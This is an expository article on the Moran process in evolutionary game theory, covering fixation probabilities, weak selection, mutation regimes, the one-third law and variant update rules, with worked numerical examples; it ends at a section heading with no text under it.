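# The Moran process: fixation probabilities under weak selection and strong mutation

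## What is the Moran process, and what do selection and mutation mean in it?

The Moran process is a mathematical model of a population of constant size. At each step one individual reproduces and one dies, and the newborn takes the dead one's place. Geneticists use the model to follow a gene variant through a population, and game theorists use it to follow a strategy, meaning a fixed way of behaving in encounters with others. Both usually ask what happens when one individual of a new type appears among N − 1 of the old type. Its descendants either spread until nobody else is left or die out.

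Selection is the tendency of better-performing types to reproduce more often. Mutation produces offspring that differ from their parent. The number of individuals of each type also changes through random drift, even when every type performs equally well, because who gives birth and who dies is partly luck.

The statistician Patrick Moran devised the model in 1958. In the geneticist Sewall Wright's older model, all individuals die together and a new generation replaces them. In *Random processes in genetics*, Moran had births and deaths happen one at a time, and found the exact distribution of two gene variants under mutation in both directions. Replacing one individual at a time makes the mathematics much simpler, as Moran wrote in *The distribution of gene frequency in a bisexual diploid population* (1958), and is more realistic for populations whose generations overlap.

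When Moran added selection, he gave one type a constant advantage. Strategies in a game rarely have one, because how well a strategy does depends on which others are present. Two 2004 papers by the same four researchers, *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues) and *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues), therefore tied the chance of reproducing to the payoffs of a game. Simulations of an equivalent rule already existed, and these papers added exact analysis. Reproduction need not be biological. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2009) describes a cultural interpretation in which people copy the behaviour of those who do well.

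### The game and its payoffs

Suppose there are two strategies, A and B. The letters a, b, c and d stand for what each earns in an encounter, and one example will serve throughout:

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A earns | a = 5 | b = 1 |
| B earns | c = 2 | d = 2 |

Strategy A is like joining a shared venture, which earns 5 if the partner also joins and 1 otherwise, while strategy B is like staying out for a safe 2. In a large population where a fraction x plays A, an A player earns 5x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 4x on average, and a B player earns 2. The difference is −1 + 4x, so A does worse than B when fewer than a quarter of the population play A, and better when more than a quarter do.

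This is a coordination game because each strategy is the best reply to itself (a > c and d > b). If both inequalities are reversed, each strategy is the best reply to the other, and the game is a coexistence game. Otherwise, barring ties, one strategy dominates, meaning that it earns more whatever the opponent does.

The standard tool for infinitely large populations is the replicator equation, in which a strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. In the example, it predicts that A vanishes if it starts below one quarter of the population and takes over if it starts above. In a finite population, the starting share doesn't guarantee the outcome, because a lucky run of births can carry A from a single individual past one quarter. The Moran process lets us calculate how often that happens.

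In a finite population the payoffs need a small correction, because nobody plays against themselves. Let i be the number of A players. Each of them meets i − 1 other A players and N − i B players, so the average payoffs are:

A's payoff = [a(i − 1) + b(N − i)] / (N − 1)

B's payoff = [ci + d(N − i − 1)] / (N − 1)

In the example, the difference between them is (4i − N − 3)/(N − 1), which approaches −1 + 4x as N grows. In a population of 100, the difference changes sign between 25 and 26 A players.

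Fitness, the quantity that governs reproduction, is 1 + δ × payoff. The 1 is a baseline that all individuals share, and δ is the selection strength. At δ = 0, the game has no effect on reproduction, so the process is neutral.

Many papers, including that of Nowak and colleagues, write fitness as 1 − w + w × payoff instead. The two versions describe the same process because only the ratio of the two fitnesses matters. Dividing by 1 − w gives 1 + [w/(1 − w)] × payoff, so δ = w/(1 − w). For small values, δ and w are nearly equal (w = 0.01 gives δ ≈ 0.0101), but w = 0.5 gives δ = 1, and w = 1, where fitness equals the payoff, corresponds to an infinite δ. δ also means little apart from the payoffs it multiplies, since payoffs ten times as large with a δ one tenth the size give exactly the same process.

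### One step of the process

Write f(i) for the fitness of an A player and g(i) for that of a B player when there are i A players. An individual's chance of being the parent is proportional to its fitness, so the parent is an A player with probability

q(i) = i f(i) / [i f(i) + (N − i) g(i)].

Death is uniformly random, and it can strike the parent too. The count of A rises by one if an A player reproduces and a B player dies, and it falls by one in the opposite case. Without mutation the chances are:

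T⁺(i) = q(i) × (N − i)/N (up by one)

T⁻(i) = [1 − q(i)] × i/N (down by one)

In all other cases parent and victim are of the same type, and the count stays where it was.

For example, in a population of N = 4 with a single A player and δ = 0.1, the A player meets three B players and earns 1, while each B player earns 2, so their fitnesses are 1.1 and 1.2. Total fitness is 1.1 + 3 × 1.2 = 4.7, and the A player is the parent with probability 1.1/4.7 ≈ 0.234. The number of A players rises if the A player is the parent and a B player dies, so T⁺ ≈ 0.234 × 3/4 ≈ 0.176. It falls if a B player is the parent and the A player dies, so T⁻ ≈ 0.766 × 1/4 ≈ 0.191. With probability 0.633 it stays the same. In a neutral population T⁺ and T⁻ would both be 0.1875, so selection makes a rise slightly less likely and a fall slightly more likely.

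Some versions of the model put the death first, as Moran did in the paper on diploid populations, and then let the survivors compete to fill the vacancy. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) compared the two orders in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*. When the random death comes first, a fit individual may die before it can reproduce, so selection has less influence relative to chance. In the four-member example, the odds of a fall against a rise are 36 to 33 with birth first and 35 to 33 with death first. The difference becomes negligible in large populations where everyone interacts with everyone, but on networks, where individuals interact only with neighbours, the order can determine whether selection favours cooperation.

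### Adding mutation

Here mutation follows the convention of Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*. With probability 1 − u the offspring inherits its parent's strategy. With probability u it takes one of the n available strategies at random, which may turn out to be the parent's own. With two strategies, then, an offspring differs from its parent with probability u/2, and the chances of moving up and down become:

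T⁺(i) = [q(i)(1 − u/2) + (1 − q(i)) u/2] × (N − i)/N

T⁻(i) = [(1 − q(i))(1 − u/2) + q(i) u/2] × i/N

In other papers, a mutant always switches strategy. If the mutation probability in such a paper is μ, then u = 2μ. A single paper can use both conventions, so it helps to check which one applies. *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (Antal, Nowak and Traulsen, 2008) uses the random-strategy rule for an imitation process and the always-switch rule for the Moran process a few pages later.

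Let u = 0.1 in the four-member example. The newborn now plays A with probability 0.234 × 0.95 + 0.766 × 0.05 ≈ 0.261. The number of A players now rises with probability 0.195 and falls with probability 0.185. A rise is more likely even though the single A player is still less fit than the B players, because most parents play B and so most mutations are from B to A. Mutation always favours the rarer strategy in this way, regardless of payoffs.

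Mutation also changes what happens at the ends. Without mutation, an all-B population (i = 0) has no A player to reproduce, so T⁺(0) = 0 and the population stays all-B. The same goes for all-A. These two states are called absorbing, and without mutation the process always ends in one of them. With mutation, T⁺(0) = u/2, so an A player appears in an all-B population after 2/u steps on average (2,000 steps if u = 0.001). Neither state is absorbing any more, so the process never settles permanently in one state. Its stationary distribution gives the share of time it spends in each state over the long run.

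### Fixation, extinction and invasion

A is fixed when it has taken over the whole population (i = N) and extinct when no A player remains (i = 0). The fixation probability ρ is the chance that a single mutant's descendants take over if no further mutation occurs, and 1 − ρ is the chance that they go extinct. For a neutral mutant, ρ = 1/N, because the population will eventually descend from just one of its N current members, and each is equally likely to be that one.

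A strategy invades if it grows, on average, while it is rare. Taylor and colleagues test this by comparing fitnesses when only one mutant is present, so selection favours A invading B if f(1) > g(1). They say that selection favours A replacing B if ρ > 1/N. The invasion test depends on a single state of the population, whereas the replacement test depends on every state between one mutant and a full takeover.

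A strategy can pass one test and fail the other. In one of their examples, the payoffs are a = 2.9, b = 1.8, c = 2.2 and d = 2, with fitness equal to payoff. A lone A player is less fit than the B players at every population size, so A cannot invade. Yet for N from 10 to 76, it takes over more often than a neutral mutant would. A's initial disadvantage is small, and if A becomes common by chance, it does much better than B. In the running example, A cannot invade either, because a lone A player earns 1 while everyone else earns 2, whatever the population size. That alone does not settle whether ρ is above or below 1/N.

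A mutant that can invade will not necessarily take over. In a very large population, the descendants of a mutant with a constant fitness advantage of 1% increase in number on average, but the lineage still goes extinct about 99 times in 100, because it usually dies out by chance while it is small.

### How strong is strong?

Whether δ or u is large depends on N, because the effects of selection and mutation are measured against drift. Near an even mixture, the count of A moves up or down by one with probability about 1/4 each per step, so drift takes on the order of N² steps to cross the population. Over that time, selection shifts the count by an amount proportional to N²δ, or Nδ as a fraction of the population. The same reasoning gives Nu for mutation.

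Suppose N = 100 and δ = 0.001, and the running game starts from an even mixture. The payoff difference there is about 1, so selection adds roughly 0.00025 A players per step, or two or three over 10,000 steps. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 70 in that time, more than enough to eliminate one strategy. Here Nδ = 0.1, and selection is weak. If δ were 0.1 instead, selection would push the count by on the order of 200 individuals over the same period, so it would usually determine the outcome long before drift had much effect.

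Formally, a result holds under weak selection if it holds to first order in the selection strength δ as δ goes to zero (Sample and Allen, 2016, *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory*). For large populations, Antal and colleagues also require Nδ to be far below 1, where N is the population size. A δ of 0.01 does not meet this condition in a population of 10,000, where Nδ = 100. Chalub and Souza (2026), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, also place the boundary at 1/N. Selection dominates if fitness differences shrink more slowly than 1/N as the population grows, and the process becomes nearly neutral if they shrink faster. If they shrink at exactly the rate 1/N, selection and random drift stay in balance.

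N steps make up roughly one generation, so Nu is the average number of births per generation in which the offspring takes a random strategy. Mutation can therefore be "strong" even when u is small. In a population of 1,000, u = 0.001 is enough to bring Nu to 1.

The two scales are independent of each other, and together they mark out four regimes:

| | Rare mutation (Nu far below 1) | Strong mutation (Nu of order 1 or larger) |
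|---|---|---|
| Weak selection (Nδ far below 1) | Usually one strategy at a time; each mutant's chance of takeover is close to 1/N | Usually several strategies at once; average frequencies nearly equal, with a slight tilt from the payoffs |
| Strong selection (Nδ far above 1) | Usually one strategy at a time; payoffs weigh heavily on each mutant's fate | Usually several strategies at once; payoffs can pull the averages far from equal |

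Population geneticists call the lower left corner the strong-selection weak-mutation regime. *The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (2010) describes mutations in this regime as occurring "one after the other". The right-hand column matters most for cultural evolution. People try out new behaviour fairly often, so Antal, Nowak and Traulsen expect learning and imitation to operate under fairly high mutation rates.

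The boundaries between the regimes are not sharp, and the boundary for mutation also depends on the game. In a coexistence game, selection keeps returning the population to a mixture, and the average time to fixation grows exponentially with N. A second mutant may therefore arrive long before the first has fixed or died out, even at a value of Nu that would be small in the running example.

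## How is the chance of fixation or extinction calculated?

Without mutation, the population must eventually become all-A or all-B. Let φ(i) be the probability that it becomes all-A when it starts with i A players. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) treats this as an absorption probability, the chance that the number of A players reaches N before it reaches 0. Therefore φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1. The fixation probability of a single A mutant is ρ = φ(1), and the probability that A goes extinct from state i is 1 − φ(i).

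### Looking one step ahead

To find the values in between, consider what can happen in one step. The count rises, falls or stays the same, and the process then carries on from wherever it landed. So φ(i) must equal the average of φ over those three outcomes:

φ(i) = T⁺(i) φ(i+1) + T⁻(i) φ(i−1) + [1 − T⁺(i) − T⁻(i)] φ(i)

The terms in φ(i) partly cancel, which leaves

T⁺(i) [φ(i+1) − φ(i)] = T⁻(i) [φ(i) − φ(i−1)].

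The terms in brackets are the increases in A's chance of fixation from having one more A player. Each increase is the previous one multiplied by the step ratio γ(i) = T⁻(i)/T⁺(i), which is above 1 where the number of A players is more likely to fall than to rise.

The rest of the derivation, as Traulsen and Hauert set it out, is addition. The first gain is φ(1) − φ(0) = ρ. The next is ργ(1), the one after that is ργ(1)γ(2), and so on up to state N. Together the N gains must take φ from 0 to 1, so they sum to 1, and therefore

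ρ = 1 / [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)⋯γ(N−1)].

When the population starts with i A players, A's fixation probability φ(i) is the sum of the first i terms in the bracket divided by the sum of all N terms. If every γ is 1, every term is 1, so φ(i) = i/N.

This formula is exact for any selection strength and for any process that moves one individual at a time between two absorbing states. Steps that leave the population unchanged take time but don't affect the result. In the Moran process, T⁺(i) and T⁻(i) share the factor i(N − i), which cancels, so the step ratio is γ(i) = g(i)/f(i), B's fitness divided by A's.

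In the running game with N = 4 and δ = 0.1, B's fitness is always 1.2, while A's is 1.1, 1.233 and 1.367 when there are one, two and three A players. The step ratios γ(1), γ(2) and γ(3) are therefore 1.091, 0.973 and 0.878, and the terms in the bracket are 1, 1.091, 1.061 and 0.932. They add up to 4.084, which gives ρ ≈ 0.245 and an extinction probability of 0.755. A neutral mutant would have a ρ of 0.25, so A's disadvantage when alone slightly outweighs its later advantage. Because γ(1) appears in every term except the first, while γ(3) appears only in the last, a handicap when the mutant is rare lowers its chance of fixation more than the same handicap when it is common.

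### Comparing the two strategies

A single B player among N − 1 A players takes over if A fails to, so ρ_B = 1 − φ(N−1). That is the last of the N gains, ρ_A γ(1)γ(2)⋯γ(N−1), and so

ρ_B / ρ_A = γ(1)γ(2)⋯γ(N−1).

All the ratios count equally in this product. In the four-member population, the product is 0.932, so ρ_B ≈ 0.228. Both strategies take over less often than a neutral mutant would, which is possible because each does badly while it is rare.

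The gap between ρ_A and ρ_B can be much wider in a larger population. With N = 100 and the same δ, the exact formula gives ρ_A ≈ 0.0082, a little below the neutral 0.01, while ρ_B is about 5 in a million. Selection starts to favour A when it makes up about a quarter of the population, but B must reach about three quarters.

With selection strength held fixed, the effect of increasing N on the fixation probabilities depends on the type of game. Antal and Scheuring derived the large-N behavior for fitness equal to payoff in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*. If A dominates B, ρ_A approaches 1 − d/b, which depends only on payoffs against B because the risk of extinction is greatest while nearly everyone is B. In a coordination game, both fixation probabilities shrink exponentially with N. For the running game with fitness equal to payoff, ρ_A is about 2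 in 100,000 at N = 100. In a coexistence game, a mutant can have a substantial chance of takeover however large N is, though the takeover may be extremely slow.

### Constant fitness

Now suppose that the mutant's fitness is r times that of everybody else, whatever the composition of the population. Every step ratio is then 1/r, the bracket is a geometric series, and

ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

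Here is what the formula gives for two population sizes:

| Relative fitness r | ρ when N = 100 | ρ when N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 1.01 | 0.0157 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.0058 | 0.0000004 |

A mutant with a 10% advantage, which is large in genetics, still dies out about 91 times in 100. Making the population ten times larger barely changes this, because the number of competitors hardly matters while the lineage is small. In the population of 100, a mutant with a 1% disadvantage takes over more than half as often as a neutral one, and over a third as often as one with a 1% advantage. So if harmful mutations are much more common than helpful ones, a small population can fix a good many of them. In the population of 1,000, a mutant with the same 1% disadvantage takes over only about once in two million times.

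The probability of fixation depends strongly on the starting number of mutants. For i mutants it is (1 − 1/r^i)/(1 − 1/r^N), which *Absorption and fixation times for evolutionary processes on graphs* (Alcalde Cuesta, Guerberoff and Lozano Rojo, 2026) gives in an equivalent form. With r = 1.1 and N = 100, the probability is 61% for ten mutants and 91% for twenty-five.

The lecture notes *Moran model* give a shorter proof alongside the recursion. It uses the quantity 1/r^i, where i is the current number of mutants. At constant fitness, the expected value of this quantity never changes, because the effects of a rise and a fall in i exactly balance. Its final value is 1/r^N if the mutants take over and 1 if they die out. Since the starting value equals the expected final value, 1/r^i = φ(i)/r^N + 1 − φ(i), and solving for φ(i) gives the formula.

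The product rule for comparing strategies also becomes very simple here. *Formal properties of the probability of fixation* (McCandlish, Epstein and Plotkin, 2013) gives it as an identity between mutations of equal and opposite effect. A mutant of relative fitness r takes over r^(N−1) times as often as one of relative fitness 1/r. With N = 100, that factor is about 2.7 for r = 1.01 and 12,500 for r = 1.1.

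### Treating frequency as continuous

The exact sum has N terms, and for most games it doesn't simplify. Population geneticists had an alternative, the diffusion approximation associated with Motoo Kimura, well before anyone applied the Moran process to games. It replaces the count i with the frequency x = i/N, treats x as continuous, and keeps only the mean and variance of its change in each step.

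For a mutant with constant advantage s = r − 1, Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models*, obtain (in the Moran case) a mean change of s x(1 − x)/N per step and a variance of 2x(1 − x)/N². The requirement that φ equal its own average one step later then turns into a differential equation,

[x(1 − x)/N²] φ″ + [s x(1 − x)/N] φ′ = 0.

The factor x(1 − x) cancels, leaving φ″ = −Ns φ′. The slope of φ therefore changes in proportion to e^(−Nsx), and with φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1 the solution is

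φ(x) = (1 − e^(−Nsx)) / (1 − e^(−Ns)).

A single mutant starts at frequency x = 1/N, so its chance of fixation is (1 − e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−Ns)). When s is small but Ns is well above 1, this is roughly s.

The diffusion formula is accurate when r is close to 1 but poor by r = 2. At N = 100 and r = 1.01, it gives 0.01574, and the exact Moran formula gives 0.01571. At r = 1.1 the values are 0.095 and 0.091, and at r = 2 they are 0.63 and 0.5. McCandlish and colleagues write the exact formula in the same form as the diffusion formula, with ln r in place of r − 1, so the whole error comes from the difference between these two terms, which is about (r − 1)²/2. *The continuous limit of the Moran process* derives the diffusion formula by letting N grow while N(r − 1) tends to a fixed number, and recovers Kimura's classical result.

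With constant fitness there's little reason to use the approximation, since the exact formula is just as short. It is more useful for games, where s varies with x. In the running game A's advantage is roughly δ(−1 + 4x), so the equation becomes φ″ = −Nδ(−1 + 4x) φ′, and

φ(x) = ∫₀ˣ e^(Nδ(y − 2y²)) dy / ∫₀¹ e^(Nδ(y − 2y²)) dy.

The integrand is largest at y = 1/4, where the two strategies earn the same payoff. This part of the range is the hardest to get past, and it gets harder as Nδ increases. For a single A player with N = 100 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a fixation probability of 0.0081, while the exact value is 0.0082. Apart from the starting frequency 1/N, the formula depends on N and δ only through their product.

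### How long fixation takes

Fixation and extinction probabilities don't measure how long either outcome takes. The average time can be calculated over all cases, whether the mutant takes over or dies out, or only over those in which it takes over. For a neutral mutant, Altrock and Traulsen (2008) give the first average as N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1)) steps and the second as N(N − 1) steps in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*.

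In a population of 100, these come to 518 and 9,900 steps, or about 5 and 99 generations. The first is much shorter because 99 out of 100 neutral mutants die out, typically within a few generations. Doubling N roughly quadruples the number of steps a successful takeover needs and doubles the number of generations.

An advantage shortens the time to fixation in large populations. According to *Moran model*, a successful mutant with a fixed small advantage s takes about (2/s) ln N generations to fix. For s = 0.1 and N = 10,000, that is under 200 generations, compared with about 10,000 for a neutral mutant. The mutant lineage first takes about (1/s) ln N generations to grow from one individual to a sizeable share of the population. It then passes through the middle frequencies quickly and almost without randomness, and takes roughly another (1/s) ln N generations to replace the last of the old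 type.

Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues find that even an infinitely fit mutant takes a mean of (N − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1)) steps to reach fixation, or about 513 when N = 100. Every parent is then a mutant, but the individual that dies is still chosen at random, so most later births replace one mutant with another.

Antal and Scheuring proved that a single A player who takes over an all-B population needs, on average, exactly as long as a single B player who takes over an all-A population. This holds for any game, even where ρ_A and ρ_B differ by a factor of more than a thousand, as they do in the running game with N = 100 and δ = 0.1. Any successful history of A, running from one A player up to N, becomes a successful history of B of the same length when read backwards. The probabilities of the two histories differ by the factor γ(1)γ(2)⋯γ(N−1), which is the same for every history. B therefore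 succeeds less often, but its successful histories have the same distribution of lengths as A's. At constant fitness, a mutant with r = 1/1.1 takes over only in unusually lucky runs, but when it does, it takes just as long on average as a successful mutant with r = 1.1.

Game payoffs change how the mean time to takeover grows with N. When one strategy dominates, or in a coordination game, it grows like N ln N steps, which for large N is much less than the neutral N(N − 1). In a coexistence game it grows exponentially, and the two strategies can coexist for longer than anyone could observe, so even a substantial fixation probability can have almost no practical meaning.

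When selection is weak, dominance does not guarantee a faster takeover. Altrock and Traulsen show that the first correction to the mean takeover time depends on the payoffs only through a − b − c + d. If A's advantage is larger against B than against A (b − d > a − c > 0), this number is negative and A's successful takeovers are slower than neutral ones, probably because selection helps A least in the later stages. In the running game the number is 4, so takeovers are faster than neutral ones, but only by about 1% at N = 100 and δ = 0.001.

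### Changing the update rule

All these figures assume that a parent is drawn by fitness and a victim at random. How much depends on that assumption?

In a well-mixed population, where everybody competes with everybody, putting the death first changes the constant-fitness formula only slightly, to

ρ = [(N − 1)/N] × (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^(N−1)).

*Fast flowing populations are not well mixed* (2017) treats this as the conventional prediction for well-mixed populations. The factor (N − 1)/N is the chance that the mutant survives the first death. For N = 100 and r = 1.1, this factor lowers ρ from 0.0909 to 0.0900.

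The number of individuals that die at once has a larger effect on the fixation probability. Alexandre and colleagues built a model in which a chosen fraction of the population is replaced at each step, ranging from the Moran process to Wright's model, in which everyone dies together. A mutant with a small advantage s fixes with probability about s in the Moran process, about 1.33s when half the population is replaced at a time, and 2s in Wright's model. The probability is lower in the Moran process because random drift per generation is twice as strong as in Wright's model, while selection per generation is the same.

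The order of birth and death matters far more on networks. In *Exact fixation probabilities for the Birth-Death and Death-Birth frequency-dependent Moran processes*, de Souza and Neves (2020) found large differences on the star, a network in which a central hub is connected to all other individuals, which have no other connections. The order matters even for a neutral mutant, whose fixation probability is proportional to one divided by its number of neighbours when birth comes first, and to its number of neighbours when death comes first. On a star of 100 individuals, a neutral mutant at the hub therefore takes over about once in 10,000 trials under birth-first updating and half the time under death-first updating. In the birth-first process, nearly all offspring come from the outer individuals and replace the hub. In the death-first process, the hub seldom dies, and its offspring fill every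 vacancy among the outer individuals.

Real populations need not follow either order strictly. *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a process that picks one of the two orders at random at each step. With an even mixture, the two biases cancel along each connection of the network, and a neutral mutant fixes with probability exactly 1/N on any connected network with two-way links, wherever it starts. Mixtures don't always give results between those of the two pure rules. In a five-member network from the paper, a neutral mutant in one position has a fixation probability of 6/31 (about 0.194) with birth first, 1/6 (about 0.167) with death first, and 1/5 with the even mixture.

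In the ordinary Moran process, an offspring often replaces an individual of its own type, which leaves the number of each type unchanged. Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak (2026), in *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process*, introduced "replacers", whose offspring always replace an individual of the other type if there is one. Their examples of possible replacers include fruit-fly cells that trigger the death of weaker neighbours, and people who focus on persuading those who disagree with them.

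For a replacer that reproduces at the same rate as everybody else, the step ratio is γ(i) = (N − i)/(N − 1). A lone replacer has no advantage, since everybody else is of the other type anyway, so γ(1) = 1. The advantage grows as replacers multiply. In the exact formula, the product of the first k ratios shrinks roughly like e^(−k²/2N), so only about the first √N terms contribute much to the sum. The fixation probability is then approximately √(2/(πN)), compared with 1/N for a neutral mutant. For N = 100, the exact value is about 0.076, more than seven times the neutral value of 0.01.

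Replacers gain even more once they are established. A single ordinary individual with the same reproductive rate displaces N − 1 replacers with probability about 2/e^(N−1), which is on the order of 10⁻⁴³ for N = 100. Pecho and colleagues show that, in a large population with very rare mutation, this protection lets replacers predominate in the long run as long as their reproductive rate is above 1/e, or about 37%, of the ordinary rate. When r is above 1, however, being a replacer hardly changes the chance of a first takeover in a large population, which stays near 1 − 1/r.

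The same protection works against replacers that reproduce faster. *Replacers and their evolutionary stability in the Moran process on graphs* (Pecho, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where both the invader and the residents are replacers, which gives a step ratio of (N − i)/(ir). The terms of the exact formula then form a binomial expansion, and the fixation probability is 1/(1 + 1/r)^(N−1). An invader that reproduces twice as fast as the residents has a 2.6% chance in a population of ten, compared with 50% in the ordinary process, and the chance keeps falling exponentially as N grows. In what the paper calls "survival of the first", almost any resident that reproduces while the invader is alone will eliminate it, because the invader is the only individual of another type to displace.

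## What does weak selection reveal about two competing strategies?

The exact formula gives a fixation probability for any game, population size and selection strength, but it doesn't show which payoffs matter. Determining in general when ρ_A exceeds 1/N requires solving polynomials whose order grows with N, as Nowak and colleagues point out. Under weak selection, it requires only comparing two simple sums of payoffs.

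### Expanding the exact formula

Let D(i) be A's payoff minus B's payoff when there are i A players. Each step ratio is B's fitness divided by A's, which is close to 1 when δ is small:

γ(i) = (1 + δ × B's payoff) / (1 + δ × A's payoff) ≈ 1 − δD(i)

The exact formula contains the product of the first k ratios, for every k from 0 to N − 1. Terms in δ² and higher powers are negligible here, and without them each product becomes a sum:

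γ(1)γ(2)⋯γ(k) ≈ 1 − δ[D(1) + D(2) + … + D(k)]

The next step is to add up the N products. D(1) appears in N − 1 of them, D(2) in N − 2, and so on down to D(N − 1), which appears once. The total is therefore

N − δ[(N − 1)D(1) + (N − 2)D(2) + … + D(N − 1)].

The fixation probability is 1 divided by this total. To first order in δ, that gives

ρ_A ≈ (1/N) {1 + (δ/N)[(N − 1)D(1) + (N − 2)D(2) + … + D(N − 1)]}.

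Since D(i) changes by the same amount with each extra A player, only sums of whole numbers and of their squares remain to be worked out. The result is

ρ_A ≈ (1/N) {1 + (δ/6)[N(a + 2b − c − 2d) − (2a + b + c − 4d)]}.

In a large population the second group of payoffs hardly matters, which leaves

ρ_A ≈ (1/N) [1 + (δN/6)(a + 2b − c − 2d)].

Swapping a with d and b with c gives the formulas for ρ_B. In the running game, a + 2b − c − 2d is 1, and the corresponding number for B is −5. With N = 100 and δ = 0.001, the fixation probabilities are:

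| | Large-N formula | With the finite-N correction | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ_A | 0.01017 | 0.01016 | 0.01015 |
| ρ_B | 0.00917 | 0.00919 | 0.00922 |

Selection slightly favours A's takeover and slightly opposes B's. About 99 in 100 A mutants still die out, as they would if the game had no effect.

The finite-N correction matters more in small populations. In the running game, ρ_A exceeds the neutral value 1/N only when N is above 5, which is why it fell just short in the four-member population. At N = 2, A is favoured exactly when b > c. The two individuals meet only each other, so lowering the opponent's payoff helps as much as raising one's own. Taylor and colleagues call such behaviour spiteful and find that its advantage fades as the population grows.

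### Why payoffs against B count double

In the expansion, the payoff difference D(i) is weighted by N − i, the number of B players. States with few A players therefore count most, and in a large population the weighted average frequency of A is 1/3. Because the payoff difference is linear in the frequency of A, its weighted average equals its value at a frequency of 1/3. The formula therefore compares the payoffs when a third of the population plays A, which are (a + 2b)/3 for an A player and (c + 2d)/3 for a B player.

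*The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics* (Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak, 2007) explains the weights by following a neutral mutant's lineage until it takes over or dies out. The population spends an average of N/i steps with i mutants. In most of those steps, an individual replaces another of its own type, so a payoff difference could not have affected the result. Only 2(N − i)/N steps, on average, change the number of mutants.

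For N = 100, the population spends an average of 100 steps with a single mutant, but only about two of them change the mutant count. It spends an average of two steps with 50 mutants, and one of those changes the count. Over all the steps that change the count, individuals of both types meet B players about twice as often as A players. Weak selection barely alters these numbers, so the neutral values suffice for a first-order result.

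*Populations under frequency-dependent selection and genetic drift* (Pfaffelhuber and Vogt, 2012) derives the same fraction from ancestry. Selection makes a difference when an A player and a B player compete for a place, and the size of its effect depends on a third individual, the opponent they face. If A began as a single mutant, the opponent can be an A player only if it and the A competitor both descend from that mutant. Each pair among the three individuals is equally likely to be the most closely related, so the opponent is most closely related to the A competitor one time in three.

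### The one-third law

In a large population, then, weak selection favours A's takeover if a + 2b > c + 2d. In a coordination game, A does better than B above the unstable balance point

x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d),

and worse below it. A therefore does better at a frequency of 1/3 exactly when x* is below 1/3. This is the one-third law of Nowak and colleagues. The balance point of the running game is 1/4, so the law is satisfied.

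The main application was the evolution of cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. In a population of players who always defect, a lone tit-for-tat player loses the first round of every encounter and ends up with less than everybody else.

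If encounters last n rounds on average, the balance point is 1/(2n − 3), so selection favours tit-for-tat taking over a large population when n is above 3. With ten rounds, the balance point is 1/17, or about 6%. The threshold for n is higher in small populations, at 6.75 rounds for N = 4 and 10.5 for N = 3. Nowak and colleagues showed that selection can favour a single cooperator, whereas earlier explanations had relied on several appearing together or in clusters.

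In a coexistence game, A does better than B when its frequency is below the balance point x*, so selection favours A's takeover if x* is above 1/3. Traulsen and Hauert's text gives this threshold as 2/3, but their inequality gives 1/3. When x* lies between 1/3 and 2/3, selection favours either strategy taking over from the other.

### Doing better than a neutral mutant or better than the other strategy

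Whether A takes over more often than B does is a separate matter from whether ρ_A exceeds 1/N. The ratio ρ_B/ρ_A is the product of all the step ratios, so each D(i) counts once, whatever the number of B players. To first order,

ρ_A/ρ_B ≈ 1 + (δ/2)[N(a + b − c − d) − 2(a − d)].

In the running game with N = 100 and δ = 0.001, the ratio is about 1.097. For large N, ρ_A exceeds ρ_B if a + b > c + d, a condition called risk dominance. A risk-dominant strategy is the better choice against an opponent equally likely to play either strategy. In a coordination game, A is risk dominant when the balance point is below 1/2. The same inequality also appears under strong mutation.

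Traulsen and Hauert describe what happens as A's payoff against itself rises and the balance point falls. The table shows this for the running game, with b, c and d fixed, using the large-N formula at N = 100 and δ = 0.001. A neutral mutant would have a value of 1 in the last two columns.

| A earns against A | Balance point | N × ρ_A | N × ρ_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.80 | 0.971 | 1.008 |
| 2.75 | 0.57 | 0.979 | 0.992 |
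| 3.5 | 0.40 | 0.992 | 0.967 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.017 | 0.917 |

In the two middle rows, selection makes both takeovers less likely. At a payoff of 3.5, A is risk dominant and takes over more often than B does, but it would take over even more often without selection.

Each strategy faces two yes-or-no tests: whether selection favors its invasion, and whether its fixation probability exceeds 1/N. The four results have 16 conceivable combinations, but Taylor and colleagues proved that only eight can occur, at any selection strength. For instance, if selection opposes the fixation of both strategies, it must also oppose both invasions.

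Population size alone can move a game from one combination of test results to another. One example from the same paper has payoffs a = 3.1, b = 1.02, c = 3 and d = 1, with fitness equal to payoff. A dominates B in an infinite population, but selection favours B on every test when N is 21 or less, and favours A on every test only when N is at least 102.

Both comparisons extend to games with more than two players. According to *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014), A takes over more often than B in a large population if A's payoffs, summed over every possible number of A players among the other participants, exceed B's payoffs summed the same way. For the comparison with a neutral mutant, the weights on the payoffs again decline as A players become more common. In a three-player game, the weights are 3, 2 and 1 for zero, one and two A players among the others.

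### Evolutionary stability in a finite population

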